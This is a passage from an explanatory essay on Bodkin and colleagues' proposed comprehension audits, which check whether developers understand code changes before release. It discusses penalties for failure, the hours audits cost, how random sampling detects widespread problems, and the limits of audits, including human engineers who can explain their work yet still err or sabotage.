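After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the work until the team has fixed the problem and shown that it understands the result. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw affected releases. A team with a smaller gap would receive a conditional pass with a deadline. Individuals would not face discipline, so that they have less reason to bluff.

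One objection is the time audits take. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or roughly 52 hours per audit, not counting the auditors' initial training. No company could spend that long on every code change. They reply that a sample is enough to reveal a widespread problem. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one that would. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. A random sample is much better at detecting a general loss of understanding than at finding the one project that matters.

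Companies racing each other might also weaken the audits, and auditors who depend on a company for access might hesitate to fail it. Nobody has yet published results from a real comprehension audit. A pilot that every team passed would be hard to interpret, because the teams might understand their work or the questions might be too easy.

A more basic objection is that people can explain an action and still be wrong about whether it is safe. In the second fictional example, an engineer gets a strange test result, repeats the test under different conditions and reports only the second result. He can describe what he did but can't justify leaving out the first result. He still passes, because Bodkin and colleagues treat this as an error of judgement that he understands, and the auditors only recommend better practice. A developer who wanted to do harm could also pass, since he would understand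 his own sabotage. Failing an audit doesn't show that the work is harmful, just as mathematicians' difficulty in following a machine-checked proof doesn't show that the theorem is false.

Bodkin and colleagues describe the audits as an early warning and a brake, and don't claim that passing one makes a system safe. For the session change, an auditor could learn more from the meeting by asking the developer for a prediction. The developer might correctly explain that the edit replaces a home-made clock with the standard one. If the auditor asked what the service will do with a session that expired an hour ago, he would say that the service would refuse it, and the auditor could then run the test in front of him.
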